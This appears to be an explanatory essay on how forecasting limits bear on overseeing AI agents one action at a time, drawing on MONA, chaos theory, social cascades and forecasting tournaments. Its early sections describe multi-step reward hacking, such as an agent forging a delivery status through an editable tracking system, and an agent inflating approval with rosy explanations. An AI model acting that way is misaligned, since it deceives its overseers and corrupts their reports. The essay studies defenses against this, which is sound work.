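# Intrinsic Unpredictability and the Limits of Forecaster Skill in Overseeing AI Actions

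## What an overseer of single actions has to foresee

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a sequence of actions such as searching, writing files, sending messages and spending money. One way to supervise an agent is to judge its actions one at a time. The overseer, who may be a person or another model standing in for one, approves or rejects each proposed action before anyone has seen its result. The verdict can determine whether a working agent may take the action, or serve as a score from which an agent in training learns. In both cases, the verdict is only as good as the overseer's forecast of what the action will lead to.

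Some events are impossible for anyone to forecast, because small disturbances grow until they make the prediction wrong. Other events surprise an overseer who lacked information or judgement that someone else had. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, but an overseer looking at a bad result often cannot tell which kind caused it.

### The shipping case

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to arrange its freight. The agent asks to book a container of machine parts on a ship due at a northern port in 24 days. The overseer sees the price, the carrier, the schedule and the agent's reasons, and approves the booking.

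The cargo might then arrive late for either of two reasons. A storm might form off the coast on day 21 and hold the ship at sea, which no forecaster could have foreseen on the day of the booking. Or the dockworkers at the northern port might strike in the third week. Their union had called a strike ballot before the agent made its request, and the trade press had covered it, so anyone who checked would have known that a strike was a real possibility.

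The manufacturer loses the same amount in both cases, but oversight failed only with the strike, because a better-informed overseer would have sent the container elsewhere.

### From summed rewards to approval

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent acts, receives a number, and training shifts it towards actions that earn higher numbers. In the ordinary version the quantity that counts is a sum over time. An agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

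$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that may follow, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The second term makes the agent take later consequences into account. If the parts arrive late on day 24, that day's poor reward counts against the booking that led to it, and after enough voyages the agent avoids ports with a ballot pending without having to be told about ballots.

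The same mechanism can reward cheating, or reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward but is not what the designer wanted. If the reward depends on the delivery date in a tracking system, the agent might learn to pick a freight forwarder whose system lets customers edit a shipment's status, and then to enter "delivered" on the due date. Picking that forwarder earns nothing extra by itself, but the agent could not edit the status without it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking multi-step when at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for the high return and neither would have been enough alone. An overseer who saw only the choice of forwarder would see a routine booking.

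Their remedy, which they developed at Google DeepMind, is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It drops the sum. The agent maximises only the reward of the step it is taking, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Left at that, the method might well produce a freight agent that always takes the cheapest sailing. So the reward for the step has two parts:

$$r = r_I + r_A$$

The immediate reward $r_I$ measures what the action achieves right away, such as a valid booking at a low price. The approval $r_A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

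During training in the shipping case, the agent proposes the northern sailing and may explain why. The overseer thinks through the next 24 days and scores the proposal. Training adds that score to the immediate reward and uses the total to adjust the agent. What happens to the ship after it sails doesn't affect the score for the booking. Later actions, such as arranging a lorry at the port, are scored separately. The overseer can also combine the immediate reward and the score into a single number, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiments with language models.

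The MONA paper states the effect as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary agent taking an action has this incentive over every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has it only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. So when a MONA agent makes the booking, it gains nothing from a tracking system that it could edit three weeks later.

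The agent still gains from impressing the overseer. A rosy account of the northern port might raise the approval, and MONA does not prevent tricks that fit inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an incentive does not guarantee good conduct, because an agent could still stumble into a multi-step hack if every step towards it happened to look good.

### Why the overseer must not look at the result

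The overseer has to score a booking on day 0, even though its result will be known on day 24, because a score based on results would bring the sum of later rewards back into training. An overseer who waited for the tracking system to report would give full marks to the forged delivery, and the choice of forwarder would earn approval for making the forgery possible. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole voyage, adds up the rewards and returns the total as "approval", which Farquhar and colleagues point out is ordinary reinforcement learning. In one of their experiments, reward hacking came back once approval depended on outcomes.

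The ban covers only the observed consequences of the agent's own action. The overseer may still read the trade press, question the agent, or commission research on port labour if the stakes justify it.

The ban does have a drawback. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, late arrivals lower the agent's reward, which corrects for whatever the designers failed to foresee. Under MONA, if an overseer who knows nothing about strike ballots approves the northern port and the ship arrives late, the next such booking earns the same approval. The agent may know about the ballot, but that knowledge changes its training only if its explanation changes the overseer's mind, because the distant future affects the reward only through the overseer's approval. Any long-range behaviour that the training deliberately instils therefore comes from the overseer's foresight.

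Two results in the appendix to *MONA* show exactly how the agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval for an action equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), then an agent that maximises $r_I + r_A$ one step at a time follows an optimal policy for the whole task. This is because the one-step objective becomes the Bellman equation, the standard condition that an optimal policy satisfies. If the approval instead reflects only the future reward an expert would be expected to achieve, the agent does at least as well as that expert, because choosing the best next step and valuing the rest at the expert's level is a known way of improving a policy. Both results assume that the approval matches these expected rewards. A real overseer has to estimate them, and the guarantees do not cover an overseer who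 gets the odds of a strike badly wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can make it hard for an agent to learn good actions whose value its overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would have found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn. In Go the board is in full view and the rules are fixed, so the experts misjudged the move because they lacked skill, not because the outcome was intrinsically unpredictable. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and offered it for later systems whose plans people could no longer check. Heath (2026) writes in *Extending MONA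 in Camera Dropbox* that the method's dependence on the overseer has since become the main engineering problem, because developers need a learned model of approval that keeps enough foresight without letting reward hacking back in.

An overseer still has to look far ahead when the steps are made smaller. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which limits the damage any one step can do and the room for tricks within it. But a one-click booking commits the container for 24 days, so the overseer of that click has to look 24 days ahead.

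### Approval-directed agents

The idea predates MONA. Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) proposed it as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not actually rate anything, because Arthur relies on predicted ratings. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval reward as a formal, testable version of a similar target.

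The central limitation, which Christiano recognized, is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. An approval-directed chess program, for example, plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano's solution is to strengthen Hugh, who in the hypothetical rating has far more time than any real decision would allow, as well as powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. MONA rules out hindsight, at least in the sense of observing what the agent's action led to, so its overseer has fewer aids than Hugh.

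The essay also shows how an overseer can go wrong by rating only whether an action is in fact the best one. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge and puts the chance of collapse at 1%. He believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives, because the ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse would be than needless caution. Christiano recommends that Hugh give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, based on what Arthur could know beforehand, and make the penalty for a wrong crossing much heavier than the penalty for needless caution.

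### Expected value and realised outcome

The bridge and the shipping case both require distinguishing an action's expected value from its realised outcome. The *expected value* is the action's average worth across everything that might follow, weighted by how probable each possibility was given what could be known at the time. The *realised outcome* is what actually followed, including the effects of luck.

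Some invented figures show how far apart they can be. Freight costs 40,000 dollars to the northern port and 46,000 to a southern port that would serve as well. A storm or strike adds 30,000 dollars on either route. Storms disrupt 3% of such voyages in this season, and strikes disrupt 2%. The southern port has no dispute under way. The table gives the expected cost as estimated by an overseer who has not heard of the ballot and by one who has heard of it and puts the chance of a northern strike at 40%.

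| | Northern port | Southern port |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer unaware of the ballot | 41,500 | 47,500 |
| Overseer aware of the ballot | 52,900 | 47,500 |

The informed overseer rejects the booking and the other approves it. If the union then votes against striking and the weather holds, the northern route costs 40,000 dollars and the approval looks wise, though it was a mistake given what could be known at the time. If the informed overseer chooses the southern port and a storm hits it, that choice costs 76,000 dollars even though it was sound.

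The decision requires little foresight. The two routes have the same expected cost when the chance of a northern strike is 22%, so an overseer who can tell that the chance is well above that doesn't need to know how the vote will go. The storm adds 900 dollars to the cost of each route, so predicting it would matter only if it threatened one route more than the other.

### The intrinsic limit, the practical limit and skill

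A forecast's *lead time*, or horizon, is the time between the forecast and the event. The *intrinsic limit* is the lead time beyond which no forecaster could predict better than the long-run average, however good the data and the model. The *practical limit* is the lead time at which the best forecasts now available stop being useful. Better instruments and models can extend the practical limit only as far as the intrinsic limit.

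Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at around 10 days. They estimate that reducing the uncertainty in the starting measurements to a tenth would extend that limit by up to 5 days. A storm that forms 21 days after the booking is well beyond either limit, so the overseer has only the seasonal average of 3% to go on.

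That verdict is provisional, because *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of atmospheric predictability as still debated, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) directly challenges the two-week figure. This section uses the storm as its example of an event that is unforeseeable on the conventional estimate.

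No comparable calculation exists for the dock strike, because nobody has equations for how a union behaves, but the case does show a gap between one forecaster and another. *Forecaster skill* is how much better a forecaster does than a simple baseline. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, from the US weather service, uses the word this way, often with the 30-year average as the baseline. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of international weather-research programmes, explicitly distinguishes skill from accuracy. It defines accuracy as agreement between forecast and fact, and skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference such as chance or the long-run average. If strikes disrupt 2 voyages in 100, an overseer who always predicts "no strike" is right 98 times but has no skill, while one who reads about strike ballots and adjusts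 the odds correctly has some.

### Which limit binds?

An overseer may fail to foresee an event because it lies past the intrinsic limit, because it lies past the practical limit, or because the overseer forecasts worse than others already can. Whichever limit the overseer reaches first determines what is worth doing about bad approvals. The manufacturer can prepare for storms three weeks away by holding spare stock, buying insurance and preferring bookings it can cancel, but a more skilled overseer would not help. For strikes, it can find a better overseer or help the present one.

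There are three views on which situation is typical. On the first, the limit on foresight comes from the world, because no forecaster could predict so much of what follows from an action that extra skill helps the overseer little. On the second, it comes from the forecaster, because most failures of foresight resemble the strike, where somebody with better information or a better method would have given better odds. On the third, the limit depends on who is predicting, with what data and computing power, and at what level of detail, so an overseer who could never foresee the storm of day 21 might still foresee a stormy month.

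## The view that the world sets the limit

On this view, the storm of day 21 is typical and the dock strike is an exception. Causes too small for anyone to measure grow until they determine large events, so much of what follows from an action is beyond the intrinsic limit. The strongest support comes from the mathematics of chaos, in which nearby starting states move apart exponentially. The argument extends less rigorously from fluids to people, where it relies on experiments and statistics.

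### How a small error grows

Suppose a forecaster has the right equations but measures the starting state with a small error $e_0$. In a chaotic system the error grows in proportion to its current size, which gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \lambda e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e(t) = e_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The constant $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$, then setting $e(T) = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the useful lead time:

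$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{e_0}$$

Halving the initial error $e_0$ raises the lead time $T$ by $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time an error takes to double. This gain is the same however small the error already is, so each further gain of that size requires halving the error again.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts a 1972 talk in which Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, said that errors in forecasting large low-pressure systems double about every three days. At that rate, extending a useful forecast from 10 days to the 21 days of the shipping case would require measurements about 13 times as precise. Extending it another 11 days, to 32, would require a further factor of 13, or about 160 times the original precision.

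Lorenz had published the standard example of chaos nine years earlier, in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963). It is a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below, with three variables:

$$\dot X = \sigma(Y - X), \qquad \dot Y = X(r - Z) - Y, \qquad \dot Z = XY - bZ$$

With $\sigma = 10$, $r = 28$ and $b = 8/3$, the solution circles one of two lobes for a while, crosses to the other, and never repeats itself. The equations contain no randomness, yet two runs that start almost together soon diverge into different lobes. How soon depends on where they start. Palmer shows that a cluster of neighbouring states stays together for some time if it starts in one region and scatters almost at once if it starts in another.

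This kind of chaos makes long forecasts harder but does not rule them out. In the 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by making the initial error $e_0$ small enough. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself proves that it is unstable, but does not establish the range at which forecasts must fail. An intrinsic limit exists only if $e_0$ cannot be made arbitrarily small, or if reducing it eventually stops helping.

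### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) proposes a lower limit on $e_0$ in an essay on pinball for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The essay reduces the game to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius $R = 2$ cm, and the gap between any two is $L = 5$ cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

A ball whose path runs a distance $b$ to one side of a disk's centre strikes the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$, and the bounce turns its path by $2\theta$. Now take a second ball on a parallel path that differs by a tiny $db_0$. It strikes at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, so the two balls leave in directions $2\,d\theta$ apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

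$$db_1 \ge 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m. At a factor of five per bounce, twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of the next disk, a ball that started an atom's width away misses it.

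With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, predictions of the ball's path would fail at the fourth bounce. Making the aim a million times more precise, to an atom's width, would delay the failure only to the twelfth, because each further bounce requires five times the precision. Heninger says nobody could aim more precisely than that, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This overstates the physics, because the principle alone would allow a far finer aim for a steel ball of about 80 grams. But correcting the error adds only about ten bounces.

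*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) builds a general argument on such cases. It disputes Laplace's 1814 idea that a vast enough intellect, given the position of everything and the forces at work, could foresee the whole future. Heninger and Johnson answer that approximate data do not yield an approximate prediction, even if exact data would yield an exact one. Data are always approximate because instruments have finite precision, outside forces affect every system, and heat causes random motion at small scales. For some tasks, then, even a machine of unlimited intelligence could not perform far above human level.

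They accept that a forecaster can still predict the statistics of the motion in simple chaotic systems, as the overseer in the shipping case does with the 3% rate of storms. In harder cases, the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even the long-run average is a poor guide.

### Steering, avoiding and planning around chaos

Good pinball players nevertheless keep a ball in play for a very long time. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Heninger takes this as confirmation that chaos limits ability. Critics of the essay argue instead that the twelve-bounce calculation doesn't limit how well anyone can play, because players can score almost endlessly while predicting only a few bounces.

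The critics add that an agent can often control what it cannot forecast. Fusion experiments confine turbulent plasma with rapid magnetic corrections, although nobody can predict its motion far ahead. An engineer can hold a pendulum upside down by vibrating its pivot fast enough. In such cases the controller needs to predict no further ahead than its next correction. Sensitivity to small causes even helps, because a small, well-timed push has a large effect.

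A capable planner can also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part, as the manufacturer does by holding spare stock. According to this reply, chaos limits an agent only if every good plan depends on predicting it, and the pinball argument doesn't show that. The pinball argument would also apply to humans, who have accomplished a great deal in a chaotic world.

These replies refute the claim that chaos caps what an intelligent agent can achieve. They are less useful to an overseer of single actions, because steering requires a chance to act again before the damage is done. There are few such chances once a container is at sea. Still, the overseer can ask whether an action leaves room for correction. It is far easier to predict whether the agent will be able to cancel a booking on day 15 than whether it will need to.

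### Why better data may buy only a finite horizon

Lorenz made a stronger claim in a 1969 paper on flows that contain motions of many sizes. He proposed that two states of such a flow that differ by a small observational error will come to differ as much as two states picked at random, within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) notes that this contradicts the logarithmic formula, under which a smaller error always makes that time longer.

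The reason is that small motions change faster than large ones. An error in a gust spoils the forecast of a cloud, and the error in the cloud later spoils the forecast of the storm around it. An error spreads from one size of eddy to the next in roughly the time an eddy takes to turn over. Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence to work out how this time depends on size. In that theory, eddies of size $\ell$ move at a speed proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$. Their turnover time is size divided by speed, so it is proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Halving the size multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63.

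Let $\tau$ be the turnover time of the largest eddies. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest after

$$T = \tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

A forecaster who observes ever smaller eddies gains less each time:

| Times the forecaster has halved the smallest size observed | Horizon, in turnover times of the largest eddies |
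|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 2.69 |
| Without end | 2.70 |

In the 2024 article, Palmer illustrates the point with a rounder ratio of one half. If a weather model forecasts well for 7 days, halving the size of its grid boxes extends that to 10.5 days, halving them again extends it to 12.25, and an infinitely fine grid extends it to only 14.

Air is viscous, however, and viscosity smooths out motion below a certain size. Below that size the logarithmic formula applies again, so in principle a forecaster who measured those tiny motions could still extend the forecast. For wind of 10 metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, a formula from Valadão and colleagues implies that each additional 100 seconds of forecast would require shrinking the initial error by a factor with more than 13,000 zeros. Long before the error became that small, it would be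 smaller than the random motion caused by heat, which better measurement can't remove.

For errors of more realistic size they replace the constant $\lambda$ with a growth rate that depends on how large the error already is. In turbulence the rate falls as the square of the error, which gives a lead time of roughly

$$T \approx \frac{T_0}{U_0^2}\left(\Delta^2 - e_0^2\right)$$

where $T_0$ and $U_0$ are the turnover time and speed of the largest eddies. Here a forecaster whose initial error is a tenth of the tolerance already has 99% of the lead time that any realistic improvement could give. Their simulations of a simplified model of turbulence reproduced the predicted growth rates.

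How far the result applies to the atmosphere depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the inverse of size) falls off as $k^{-p}$, halving the size multiplies the turnover time by $2^{(p-3)/2}$. Kolmogorov's value of $p = 5/3$ gives the factor of 0.63. At $p = 3$ the factor is 1, so each halving adds as much forecast time as the last and the horizon is no longer finite. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model was that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy spectrum.

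Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, regarded the finite barrier as unproved for the exact equations of fluid motion and as intermittent in the real atmosphere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that large-scale errors, which better observation could reduce, may often limit regional forecasts, rather than errors from the smallest scales.

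In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue that a butterfly's flap in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out so small a disturbance. In the simulations by Valadão and colleagues, a disturbance that small did shrink at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then grew. If it shrank below the level of thermal noise, nobody could tell it apart from the noise. But even if the flap isn't to blame for the tornado, forecasting is no easier, because the noise grows in the same way.

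Lorenz's 1969 model, with constants chosen to resemble the atmosphere, gave a prediction horizon of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

### Hit songs and shared links

No one has equations like these for a society. Some physical unpredictability does pass into human affairs, as when a storm delays a ship, and Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically. They say it is still unsolved whether a whole brain amplifies atomic noise into behaviour. Running the same piece of history several times and comparing the results would give more direct evidence, and three sociologists did this for one small market.

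Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) described the experiment, known as Music Lab, in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly split the rest among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs, and all download counts began at zero.

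A song that did well in one of the eight worlds could do badly in another, so the songs' appeal did not settle their success. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who chose without seeing the counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest in the eight worlds than among the listeners who chose without the counts. In a second run, the site listed songs in order of downloads, which made the counts harder to ignore, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

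Early downloads attracted later ones, so chance differences among the first visitors grew, much as a small error does in a fluid. But the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, so a good judge of music could have ruled out many outcomes, even without being able to predict which song would win.

Ten years later Watts and four colleagues looked for a similar limit outside the laboratory. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using only what was knowable before anyone had shared it. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who always predicts the average scores 0. If a forecaster knew everything relevant about the link and its sender, whatever variation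 remained would be luck:

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\text{average variance among links that start out alike}}{\text{variance among all links}}$$

Their data covered 852 million tweets from February 2015, sent by about 51 million users, with links to 100 popular English-language sites. They trained statistical models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Facts about the content, including how well the same link had done before, gave an $R^2$ below 0.05. Basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. The sender's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 on the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. Once the models included the sender's past success, other features added almost nothing.

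More than half of the variation remained unexplained. This could be due to luck or to something the models missed, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two using the Twitter data. So they simulated a network of 7 million users in which each link had a known infectiousness and spread by chance from person to person. They ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for every combination of sender and infectiousness, and measured how much the outcomes varied among cascades with the same combination.

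With perfect knowledge and equally infectious links, the ceiling on $R^2$ was 0.93 in the settings that best matched Twitter. When infectiousness varied by 15% from link to link, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each link's exact infectiousness. This is probably because more infectious links have larger and more erratic cascades. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the ceiling. In one setting, $R^2$ fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

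Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is close to what they had achieved. Their simulation only partly supports this conclusion, because they assumed its randomness. They programmed each user to pass on a link with a certain probability, but real users have reasons, some of which a better-informed forecaster might know. The same reservation applies to Music Lab, whose worlds differed in who arrived and in what order. Both studies are strong evidence that no one in a marketer's position could have picked the winners in advance, but weaker evidence that any forecaster would have failed.

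Forecasts are much more accurate once a cascade has begun. A film's opening weekend is a good predictor of its total takings, but, as Martin and colleagues point out, the figure comes too late to help a studio decide which film to make. An overseer who must approve an action in advance has the same problem, while one who monitors an agent as it works can see the early results and intervene.

### Elections and wars

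Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the idea of a ceiling to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess in only a few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they argue, human performance is already close to the limit because the "irreducible error" is high, meaning that chance in the events themselves makes mistakes unavoidable. Their two examples are geopolitical forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when they work in teams with simple automated tools.

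They make some allowance for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, a mismatch between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur. They do not appear to have withdrawn or revised the prediction since. Khoja bet against it in *AI and Its Consequences*, giving a 60% chance that AI would outperform most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026. The outcome is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI has caught up with the best humans, while Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test questions are unlike the novel ones decision-makers face.

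The argument assumes both that chance limits how well anyone can predict geopolitics and that trained forecasters are already close to that limit. Evidence for the first premise is not evidence for the second. Elections and wars may well involve a great deal of chance, as hit songs do, but forecasters could still get better at predicting the rest. Luck also plays a large part in the outcomes the Twitter study predicted, yet more data and better features raised the $R^2$ from about 0.34 in an earlier model to 0.48. Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how close people are to the limit in geopolitics.

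Even if both premises hold, the prediction is about trained people, preferably working in teams. The manufacturer's overseer, who had not heard of the strike ballot, would still be far below a ceiling just above the best human forecasters.

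## The view that the forecaster sets the limit

On the second view, most missed consequences resemble the dock strike, which would not have surprised a reader of the trade press. The evidence comes mainly from forecasting contests, in which many people assign probabilities to the same events and the organisers compare their scores. If some people reliably do much better than others, an intrinsic limit cannot explain the others' extra errors.

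### Twenty years of expert predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or gaining ground at the next election. Tetlock then waited to see what happened, and the project ran for almost 20 years.

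Tetlock rejects the conclusion many readers drew, that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, still puts it nearly that way. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) restates the finding that specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple extrapolation of base rates. Accuracy fell as events grew more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes Tetlock as saying that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out.

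Experts who cannot beat a base rate may have reached an intrinsic limit, or they may forecast badly. Two results that Kokotajlo describes point to bad forecasting. Formal statistical models beat every group of experts, so the experts were missing usable information. The experts' scores also varied with how they thought. "Foxes", who drew on many small ideas and doubted their own powers of prediction, scored highest, and "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, scored lowest.

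### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. The volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Each question stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could revise their answers until it closed.

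The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

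The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. A Brier score measures the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Mellers and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 to 2, in which someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
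| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Everyone did worse at longer lead times, but superforecasters in the first week were as accurate as untrained individuals in the last. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that over all four years superforecasters looking 300 days ahead beat ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. So ordinary forecasters fell well short of even the practical limit on these questions.

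Luck explains little of this. If scores were pure luck, about 2% of one year's superforecasters would reach the top 2% again the next year, but about 70% did. The gap also reflects advantages other than talent, because superforecasters worked alongside other top performers and put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. An overseer who must give one verdict in advance cannot keep revising it, so the first-week column is closest to the overseer's position, and the gap is still wide there.

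The evidence for training and teamwork is cleaner because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. Kokotajlo cites a 6 to 11% improvement from less than an hour of training and an average 23% advantage for teams over individuals. Tetlock has also said that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 or 30%, even though the analysts had classified information.

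### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament data to work out what made the better forecasters more accurate. Their BIN model divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise, which they illustrate with a coin game.

A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variation in these forecasts reflects *information*, because they vary with the outcome. A person who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and this forecast shows *bias* because it is too high on average. Another person mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first. This person's forecasts also swing between 50% and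 0%, but the swings are *noise* because they are unrelated to the outcome.

To measure the three parts, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence that bears on an event, including evidence that does not exist yet. The total is a number $Z^*$ with a variance of 1, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the evidence is another number, $Z$. Then

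$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathbb{E}[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

$$\text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, measures how much the forecaster's reading moves with the truth. Information ranges from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise is the remaining variation in the forecaster's reading.

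In the shipping case, an overseer who has never heard of the ballot lacks information. One who thinks every ballot ends in a strike is biased. One who estimates the chance of a strike at 20% on Monday and 60% on Thursday from the same facts is noisy.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Untrained individuals had an information score of 0.32 and a noise score of 1.02, while superforecasters had 0.60 and 0.28. The table shows their estimates as shares of the total improvement.

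| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained ones | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 50% | 32% | 17% |

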